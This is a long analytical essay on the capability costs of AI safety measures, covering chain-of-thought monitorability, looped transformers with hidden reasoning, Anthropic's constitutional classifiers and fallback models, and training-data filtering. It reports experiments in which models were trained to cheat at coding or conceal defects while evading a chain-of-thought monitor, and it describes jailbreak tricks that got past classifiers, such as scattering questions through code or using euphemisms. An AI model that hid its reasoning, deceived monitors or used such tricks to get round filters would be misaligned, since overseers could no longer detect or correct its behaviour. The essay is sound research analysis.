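The disadvantage of a more readable system can be expressed as extra computing power or as lower accuracy. In an invented example, a large model answers 80 per cent of a test's questions correctly using 1,000 tokens each, and a more readable model a quarter of its size needs 6,000 tokens per question to do as well. Computing power per token is roughly proportional to model size, so the small model uses 6,000/4 = 1,500 units for every 1,000 used by the large one, or 50 per cent more for the same accuracy. If the developer instead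 used that extra computing power to let the large model think longer, its score might rise to 82 per cent. The more readable system would then score 2 points lower at equal computing power.

OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both quantities and calls the capability loss "small" in its summary, a description that needs some caution. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's monitorability was well out of line with the others', possibly by chance. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, and a smaller model may fall further behind a larger one on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI also did not count waiting time, although a model that writes six times as many tokens will often take longer to answer.

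A developer can make this exchange only if a smaller model can reach the required capability. When the largest model is already reasoning for as long as is useful, there may be no smaller model that can match it. The exchange is therefore least likely to be possible on the hardest tasks, where an overseer may most want to read the reasoning.

Developers can also ask a model for more reasoning after it has answered. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new chains of thought. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had done little thinking at first, and repeating the question improved it further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up answers. If a follow-up adds 30 per cent to the reasoning tokens and a developer asks one on 5 per cent of requests, the average overhead is 1.5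 per cent. However, an agent may already have taken a harmful action before anyone asks about it.

### Leaving the chain of thought out of training

In a March 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers argued that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can teach it to hide its bad reasoning while continuing to misbehave. They used the term "monitorability tax" for the improvement a developer gives up by avoiding such training. OpenAI now aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on chains of thought, according to Guan and colleagues.

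The forgone improvement is hard to measure. A proper estimate requires training a second model with the pressure applied, which is very expensive for a frontier model. The monitor also can't be used to compare the two models, because the second has learned to satisfy it. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor. They selected a version that often cheated and concealed it. This version cheated in 86.3 per cent of its programs, and the monitor caught 1.4 per cent of those cases. Including false alarms, the monitor would have flagged only about 1.6 per cent of all the programs, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the training was very successful. The researchers could measure the cheating because they had withheld some of the tests from the model.

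The policy is also a matter of degree. A developer can avoid "strong" pressure on the chain of thought and still train it with language rewards or penalties for long reasoning. The capability a developer gives up therefore depends on which kinds of training it rules out.

Training that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor can also make it shorter, which is a benefit researchers can measure. In the GPT-OSS-120B experiment described earlier, Anwar and colleagues rewarded short reasoning only when the answer was correct. After 200 steps, the model's average chain of thought on GPQA Diamond had shrunk from 70.8 sentences to 24.1, and its monitorability had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4 that combines legibility and coverage. A developer who skips this training avoids the 0.31-point drop, but the model's reasoning stays about three times as long. The second round of training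 recovered a little over half of the lost points and lengthened the average chain to 34.8 sentences. The 0.31-point loss is small, but an average rating does not show whether the model omitted the steps a monitor would have needed.

### Monitorability under ordinary reinforcement learning

Leaving the chain of thought alone is more attractive if it stays readable without special training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested this on two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. They trained copies on different kinds of task for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. They then measured monitorability by g-mean², mainly by planting hints in questions. The table shows average changes for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge tests.

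| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, code, science and instruction following | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| The same mixture without instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability rose early in training with every kind of data, then mostly levelled off. The early gains are probably somewhat overstated, because each is the best of several noisy scores. The averages also hide some losses. For example, training Qwen3-4B on science made its reasoning considerably less monitorable on code and sandbagging tests.

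In two of OpenAI's frontier RL runs, monitorability similarly rose in the early steps and then changed little. Ordinary RL can therefore improve both capability and monitorability for a time, without the developer having to trade one for the other. OpenAI cautions that much longer runs could still reduce monitorability.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that monitorability is "orthogonal" to capability. The correlations they found between the two were mostly weak and changed sign between models and subjects. On mathematics, the correlation was positive for the DeepSeek model and negative for Qwen3-4B. A developer therefore cannot assume that a stronger model will be easier or harder to monitor. Allowing longer outputs during training sometimes raised performance but reduced the gain in monitorability, so some choices involve a trade-off.

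Developers can improve monitorability with little extra compute through their choice of training data. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on the mixture without instruction following, then for another 600 on instruction following alone. Qwen3-4B's highest monitorability score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for the mixture alone, and the DeepSeek model's was 0.57, compared with 0.42. The extra steps use compute only once and do not directly reward the chain of thought. However, training on instruction following alone did not consistently improve general capability, so a developer would have to check that the last stage does not undo earlier capability gains.

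A higher score may also overstate how much the reasoning reveals. The gains came with more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, but the researchers found less evidence that the answers had come to depend more on the written reasoning. A model that attends more to the prompt may simply mention a planted hint more often, which would help a monitor on these tests but not help it detect a plan the model formed by itself.

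### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Before reasoning models became common, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write legible solutions to grade-school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They first rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

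Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to predict whether solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds were correct.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so.

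The sneaky solutions expose weaknesses in the verifier, which it can correct in the next round. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that batch. In the version that worked best for legibility, the reward for the helpful role was

R = V′, if the solution is correct and V′ > 0

R = −V′, if the solution is wrong and V′ > 0

R = −1, if V′ ≤ 0

This reward is designed to put being convincing ahead of being correct. A correct solution with V′ = −0.1 gets −1, while a wrong one with V′ = 0.2 gets only −0.2, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. When Kirchner and colleagues put correctness first, the training went less well.

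After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than that model had. But it was still less accurate than the version trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues called a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at 60 per cent and that of the correctness-only version at 80 per cent.

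The result depended on the verifier's size. Training worked with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining computation. A verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy but poor legibility, while training with one that used a ten-thousandth was unstable and made both accuracy and legibility worse. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but the results suggest that the accuracy a developer gives up depends on how capable the intended reader is.

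Kim and Lee ran a similar game with Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model, and tested it on 1,024 problems.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Trained only for correctness | 57.0 |
| Prover-verifier game | 22.3 |
| Correctness training plus a separate translator | 56.9 |

The game lowered accuracy by 34.7 points, which supports the original finding that it reduces accuracy but not the original estimate of how much. Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm from the original study, and their prover could not reason before writing its proof. They acknowledge that this lack of reasoning may have caused much of the loss. They also had more reason to tune their own method than the game it was meant to replace.

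In Kim and Lee's method, one model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8 per cent of the test problems, so it could have changed accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence of a negligible loss than similar average accuracy before and after translation would be. The method does require more computing power to train the translator and generate a second solution to each problem. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

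A translated solution is also less useful for some kinds of oversight. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from an explanation of how the model reached it. A checkable proof is enough for a mathematics problem, but an overseer who wants to know whether an agent plans to deceive a user needs the reasoning behind its actions, which a translation written to convince a verifier may leave out.

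### Training the chain of thought to be informative

Anwar and colleagues used a reward that needs neither a monitor nor examples of misbehaviour. The model writes n chains of thought z and outputs o for the same prompt x. The reward for chain i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ln p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens and p is the model's own probability. Suppose the output is one token long and has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought but 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because the chain would reveal nothing about the output beyond what the prompt already did.

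A model could earn this reward by developing a private code in which harmless-looking phrases stand for particular outputs. Anwar and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. They also focused training on the least informative chains.

The amount of reasoning the models produced changed very differently from one experiment to another.

| Model and task | Average length before | Average length after | Result for monitoring |
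|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, harmful requests | 482 tokens | 429 tokens | Balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained to conceal product defects | 124 tokens | 122 tokens | Share of deceptive answers caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained to cheat at coding | 53 tokens | 237 tokens | Share of cheating caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4% |
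| GPT-OSS-20B, ethical judgements | 33 sentences | 61 sentences | Share of chains with a passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 15% to 18% |

In the first two cases, the models became easier to monitor without using more tokens. For the ethical judgements, the reasoning almost doubled in length, and the measured improvement was well within the margin of error. Longer reasoning alone was not enough to make cheating easy to catch. When the researchers rewarded the coding model only for length, it wrote about as much, but the monitor caught 3.9 per cent of the cheating.

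The coding model's share of genuinely correct programs also rose, from 11.2 to 48.6 per cent. The model had started from a version trained to cheat, so the result shows that repairing a badly trained model can improve both its capability and its monitorability. An ordinary model might not improve in the same way.

The coding results also show why a monitorability score should be reported with a capability score. Without the penalty for changing what chains of thought mean, the monitor caught 54.5 per cent of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1 per cent of the other programs. These average rates give a g-mean² of about 0.44, which is better than the full method's 0.36. But only 20.7 per cent of the programs were genuinely correct, less than half the share for the full method, though this figure varied greatly between training runs.

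### The forgone benefit of hidden reasoning

In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. This limits how much step-by-step reasoning the model can do before it has to write any of it down. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times, and some other designs carry internal states forward in place of written reasoning. Both let the model do more reasoning between readable steps.

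Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through nothing an overseer can interpret. If written tokens count as interpretable and internal states do not, then roughly

opaque serial depth ∝ L × R × S

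where L is the number of layers, R is the number of passes through them and S is the number of consecutive steps taken without writing text. An ordinary transformer has R = S = 1. With 80 layers, a second pass would raise the total from 80 to 160, while 1,000 consecutive hidden steps would raise it to 80,000. A small amount of looping therefore poses a much smaller problem than a model that can think indefinitely without writing.

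The measured benefits of hidden reasoning so far are mainly in speed. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, report that earlier methods of hidden reasoning were less accurate than written reasoning in models with more than a billion parameters, and that the gap grew with model size. Their method, LOTUS, came within 1 point of written reasoning on grade-school math with a 3-billion-parameter model. It completed the thinking phase 2.5 times as fast as a model that wrote short equations, and 6.9 times as fast as one that wrote full sentences.

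LOTUS saves time by working on all the reasoning positions at once, but it repeats the calculation several times, so total computation may fall much less than the waiting time, or even rise. Its reasoning also remains partly readable. LOTUS learns from written solutions, and Fan, Svete and Lee could recover most of the intermediate steps by converting its internal states back into words. A model that developed hidden reasoning through RL, with no written solutions to imitate, might be much harder to decode.

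Looping may be more valuable when a model also reasons in text. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that one extra pass worked best in a coding model and, by itself, raised scores by less than ten points. Combining the loop with a written chain of thought produced a larger gain than the two produced separately. Developers of reasoning models may therefore give up more capability by rejecting looped designs than tests without written reasoning would suggest. The larger combined gain also gives developers who adopt looping a reason to keep the written reasoning.

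Some unusual designs may reduce readability only slightly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, although future models with different architectures or much more RL might not.

The benefit to frontier models is harder to estimate. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that the looped design that press reports attribute to GPT-6 Astra can get more performance from a smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would leave Astra dependent on written reasoning for long problems. But the figure describes depth, and to estimate how much capability a developer would lose by avoiding the looped design, we would need to know how much the design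 added. The guess from the informal poll described earlier, that hidden reasoning would eventually be ten times as efficient, goes well beyond what these experiments have shown.

Hidden reasoning could still grow even if developers rejected looped designs. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when pretraining gives them lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text more accurately. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. Lower perplexity is a main aim of pretraining, so a developer who wanted to prevent all growth in hidden reasoning would have to give up much of the progress in its models. That would sacrifice far more capability than choosing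 one architecture over another.

*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, suggests measurements that would make this cost easier to estimate. Redwood asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, with outside verification. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) provides a working definition that treats natural-language text as the points where an overseer can follow the computation. Redwood also asks companies to publish a policy on trading performance against monitorability, along with stress tests in which researchers prompt or train a model to carry out a harmful task without revealing it in its chain of thought.

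To supplement or replace depth, Redwood Research proposes comparing how much a new design improves a model's overall capability with how much it improves capability without a chain of thought. Suppose a design raises a model's score on a general capability index by 4 points, and past improvements of that size raised the score without a chain of thought by 3. If the new design raises the score without a chain of thought by 8, it has added 5 points more hidden ability than usual. The developer could then weigh those 5 points against the 4 points of overall capability it would lose by rejecting the design.

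Depth alone can miss other risks. For example, agents that share parts of their internal memory could communicate in ways no overseer can read while adding little to the measured depth. Redwood also wants the reports to include internal prototypes close to the frontier, partly because it is easier for a company to abandon a design early in development than later.

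## Filters on outputs and on training data

Readable reasoning helps an overseer only if someone intervenes when the reasoning looks dangerous. Output filters block dangerous responses automatically, but they use computing power on every request and sometimes block harmless responses too. Training-data filters remove dangerous material before the model learns from it. They take little computing power, but they can leave gaps in the model's knowledge that are hard to fill later.

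### How a classifier screens requests and answers

Most output filters are classifiers, models that read a piece of text and score how likely it is to be harmful. The system blocks anything that scores above a threshold t, which leads to two error rates:

over-refusal = P(score > t, given that the request is harmless)

missed harm = P(score ≤ t, given that the request is harmful)

Raising the threshold t reduces over-refusal but increases missed harm, and reducing both requires a better classifier. Because harmful requests are rare, most blocked requests can be harmless even when the over-refusal rate is low. Suppose ten requests in a million are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of the rest will block about 500 harmless requests to stop nine harmful ones.

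*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting tricks that get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a field. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated training examples of both kinds. The researchers disguised many of these examples using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaking techniques, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise harmful content in unfamiliar forms.

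One classifier reads the user's prompt. A second reads the answer as the guarded model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as this estimate crosses the threshold. Users can therefore start reading before the whole answer has been checked, but a single mistakenly high estimate is enough to cut off a long answer.

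Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the filter could wrongly block at most 5 per cent of single questions and add at most 0.5 percentage points to the rate for longer conversations. On OR-Bench, a set of requests that mostly look more dangerous than they are, it could add at most 5 percentage points. The amount of over-refusal therefore depended partly on the limits they chose.

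### The 0.38-point increase in refusals

Anthropic's prototype classifier system refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, because its designers had put security first. A later version permitted more topics and used new thresholds and smaller classifiers. When Sharma and colleagues used it to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate of automated jailbreaks fell from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations randomly sampled from free and Pro users. Sharma and colleagues estimated the inference overhead at 23.7 per cent of the unguarded model's computing cost, based on the cost per token on sampled traffic and assuming an efficient implementation.

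An increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, describes the increase as not statistically significant. Its error bars treat each version's refusal rate as a separate proportion. If the unguarded model had refused, for example, 50 of the conversations (1 per cent), the guarded model would have refused 69. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would be about 0.42 points, so the interval would just include zero.

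A paired analysis would probably give a different result. A classifier can block an answer but cannot make the guarded model answer something it would have refused. If both versions started from the same answers, the filter added 19 refusals and removed none, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the increase would then be about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. If Anthropic generated new answers for each version, some of the difference could come from the model's own randomness. Either way, the lack of statistical significance is poor evidence that the filter blocked nothing extra.

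The 0.38-point figure also applies only to a filter against chemical weapons, not to filtering dangerous knowledge in general. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method with the prototype's constitution, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74 per cent.

Developers can also reduce over-refusal by using a larger classifier, which takes more computing power. In tests with five sizes of classifier, larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms, so a developer could instead block fewer harmless requests without letting more attacks through.

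### Screening in two stages

A developer can avoid running a large classifier on everything by having a cheap one decide which requests need a closer look. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the expected cost per request as

C = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first stage, C₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage escalates. They leave harmful requests out because these are too rare to affect the average. If the first classifier costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10 per cent of traffic, the total is 1/3 + 0.1, or 43 per cent of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of that total, so making it cheaper brings the largest further saving.

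A linear probe makes the first stage almost free. While the guarded model processes each token, it produces a long list of internal numbers, h. The probe turns these into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are values learned in training and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed h, so the probe only has to calculate a weighted sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion.

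In the earlier study, the better probes detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier costing 2 per cent as much as the guarded model. Retraining only the model's final layer did slightly better than a separate classifier with an overhead of about 25 per cent. Some of the costs in that study are illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details of the models. The attacks in the test data had also been aimed at other classifiers. This matters especially for a two-stage filter, which catches a harmful request only if both stages flag it:

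P(caught) = P(stage 1 flags it) × P(stage 2 flags it, given that stage 1 did)

An attacker who finds a way past the weak first stage never faces the strong second one.

The 2026 study tested four filters against people paid to break them. Attackers had found they could scatter a forbidden question through computer code, or have the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". A classifier that checks only the answer may miss both tricks, so Cunningham and colleagues built an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. Such disguises can also leave the attacker with a less capable model. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one disguise and 32.3 per cent with another.

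In the final system, a probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5 per cent of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The table compares the four filters. A serious vulnerability is an attack that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Filter | Computing power (older system = 100) | Production traffic refused (%) | Serious vulnerabilities found |
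|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050 | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in computing power, compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which used the most computing power of the four (150/3.5 ≈ 43). The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the older system and 8-fold compared with the two-stage cascade. The cascade itself used 5.4 times less computing power than the exchange classifier, but switching to a newer classifier accounts for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the two-stage design and other changes.

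Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds "roughly 1%" in computing power, which is broadly consistent with the table. If the older system added 23.7 per cent, as in the 2025 study, 3.5 per cent of that is about 0.8 per cent. The match is only approximate because the older system in the table used a smaller answer classifier than the one in the 2025 study. The 1 per cent figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, whereas the new system's refusal rate comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same filter would make up a larger share of the cost of running a cheaper model.

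The refusal figures also have different baselines. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop by comparing the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38-point increase from 2025. The older system in the table refused 0.073 per cent of queries, and the drop from that baseline is about 32 per cent. The final system refused slightly more than the two-stage cascade did. Anthropic describes the 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The figure comes from a month-long "shadow deployment" on real traffic, in which a filter normally only records what it would block.

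These comparisons assume that the filter that uses less computing is at least as secure, and the evidence for that is weaker than the table suggests. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The attackers also faced a partly different set of questions and rewards. It is more reassuring that nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in reasonable detail, whereas four attacks on the older system did. The apparent gain in security over the older system could be due to chance, although the computing savings are far too large for chance to explain.

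### Why average refusal rates mislead

An average over all traffic combines groups of users who have very different experiences:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where w is each group's share of requests and r is its over-refusal rate. Suppose 1 per cent of requests concern biology and the filter wrongly blocks 5 per cent of those but nothing else. The average is 0.05 per cent, the same as the figure for Anthropic's final system, yet a biologist who asks 20 questions a day would lose about one of them every day.

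Both classifier studies found signs of such concentration, so a mathematics student or a novelist might never notice either filter. Sharma and colleagues report that refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions. In the later study, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a much broader filter. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the system tells the user. Anthropic released the same underlying model to selected organisations as Claude Mythos 5, without some of the safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the safeguards trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions on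 average. It says it tuned them cautiously and that they sometimes catch harmless requests.

The 5 per cent figure is not comparable with the 0.05 per cent for the earlier filter. A session may contain many requests, and one flagged request is enough for it to count. If every session had 20 requests and each triggered the filter independently, 5 per cent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 per cent of requests. Fallback also costs the user less than a refusal does. The loss is the difference between the two models' answers, so the average cost is

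P(fallback) × (value of Fable's answer − value of Opus's answer)

If fallback lowered the chance of finishing a task by 10 percentage points and happened in 5 per cent of sessions, the average loss would be 0.5 percentage points. For a security engineer who encountered it in 80 per cent of sessions, the average loss would be 8 percentage points.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought delaying the launch by weeks or months to refine the classifier would be worse for users as a whole. After Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in testing. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallback, now to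 the newer Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Some of this loss is intended. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity evaluations, as it should if the filter works. Measuring the unintended loss requires tasks that the filter was never meant to block, and the September release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 provided some. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards, so the difference between their scores isolates the effect of the filter.

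paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a personal blog, draws attention to the two models' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. The benchmark's 66 tasks cover fields such as physics simulation, formal proofs and GPU performance, and paddo points out that none of them is about cybersecurity. Anthropic nevertheless attributes the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened.

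paddo considers the 5.1-point gap real because the standard error is about 2 points per model. Those standard errors actually give the difference a 95 per cent margin of about 5.5 points, slightly more than the gap itself. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence than the averages, because the company could see which tasks the safeguards had interrupted. But it describes the safeguards in that test as "earlier, less precise" ones, so the loss with the released version may be smaller.

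Benchmarks can also overstate what users lose. According to paddo, Anthropic scored Fable zero on two other tests for any task where the safeguards intervened. A user would often get a useful answer from the older model instead. Zero may be about right for some developers, though, because when the safeguards intervene on a request made through Anthropic's API, Fable 5 blocks it by default instead of passing it to the older model, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki.

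Users noticed the filter's effects without knowing the cause. In July, according to paddo, many complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside benchmark then showed that the model was unchanged and that the classifier was passing some of the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, one commenter on the forum Hacker News still found Fable unusable for writing rules that detect cyberattacks, a defensive task. These anecdotes cannot show how common the problem is, but an average over all sessions would hide this kind of problem.

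Fallback can reduce safety as well as capability. When attackers in a test tried to hijack Fable 5.1 through instructions hidden in material it was reading, the safeguards passed 64 per cent of requests to an older fallback model. Every successful attack was among those requests, and none was among the 2,826 that Fable answered itself. The comparison is not entirely fair to the older model, because the classifier sends it the requests that look most dangerous. However, paddo also quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with fallback did a little worse on alignment tests than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models sometimes complied where Mythos would have declined.

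### Later figures on false alarms

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports Anthropic's figure of 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity false positives with the new release. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This is probably the same 85 per cent reduction as the one from August, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the new models have the same biological safeguards it deployed with Fable 5. Multiplying the two 85 per cent figures together would therefore probably count one reduction twice.

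A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A 60 per cent reduction could mean that the filter wrongly interrupts 4 per cent of security sessions instead of 10 per cent, or 20 per cent instead of 50 per cent. Separate rates for biology, security and other work would be more useful to a prospective user than either percentage.

Anthropic's definition of a false positive also seems to vary. In August, the company included harmless requests that fall inside its "safety margin", meaning requests close enough to clearly dangerous ones that it blocks them as a precaution. The September system card defines false positives as uses the classifier "is not intended to block". It also describes a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, because the model is better at hacking. Harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose might not count under the second definition, so the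 improvement for users could be smaller than 60 per cent. According to the card, Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

With the September release, Anthropic also cut the charge for reusing already processed text by 75 per cent, but kept the base price at 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens. The company estimates that typical workloads billed by the token will cost 25 per cent less. Virologists benefit from the discount as much as other users, but it does not give them the stronger model's answers.

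Verified access addresses the concentrated loss more directly. Anthropic's programme for life scientists gives vetted organisations a version with more permissive biology safeguards. Few people in these organisations are likely to want a weapon, so a higher threshold for blocking their requests lets through less harm than the same threshold would for the public. Users who qualify have fewer requests blocked, but they must apply first. According to paddo, the programme is open only to organisations in the United States, so biologists elsewhere still get the standard filter.

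### Removing dangerous training data

Output filters work only while a model runs on computers the developer controls, because anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without the filter. Developers of open models therefore have a stronger reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model released in October 2026. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81. The drop was intended, so it should count as a loss to legitimate users only if they needed those skills for defence. The safety gain was limited, since the previous model had scored 33 per cent and the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Much of its hacking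 ability may come from general programming skill, which removing texts about attacks would leave largely intact.

To find the collateral loss, Moonshot would have to compare the same two versions on ordinary programming and other harmless work. The available evidence on other skills only compares the finished model with its competitors. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's model led all open models on a general index of ability in early December. The Rundown AI reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that it beat Amazon's new open model on two coding tests. The model is therefore still strong at programming and in general ability, but these results cannot show whether it would have been stronger with the missing material.

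In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues compared several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained all of them from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. A list of keywords picked out suspicious documents and a trained classifier examined only those, so filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training. The developer filters the training data once, whereas an output filter uses extra compute on every request.

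The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning this knowledge when trained on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after training could withstand. For an open model, this resistance is filtering's main advantage over teaching the model to refuse, which users can undo with a little further training.

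The lack of observed loss is encouraging, but the experiment could miss damage that would matter in a frontier model, because a model with 6.9 billion parameters has little expertise in advanced biology to lose. Tests of unrelated abilities would also miss losses in subjects close to the removed material, such as vaccine research, where collateral loss is most likely.

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, described earlier, every filter used to remove medical knowledge involved some trade-off with knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. The intended loss of medical knowledge also grew with scale. At the largest scale they tested, an unfiltered model could reach the same medical ability as a token-filtered one with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, by contrast, the collateral loss on other subjects was equivalent to about 6 per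 cent more training computation. The two figures come from different methods and subjects, but they suggest that removing knowledge can reduce ability far more in the target area than outside it.

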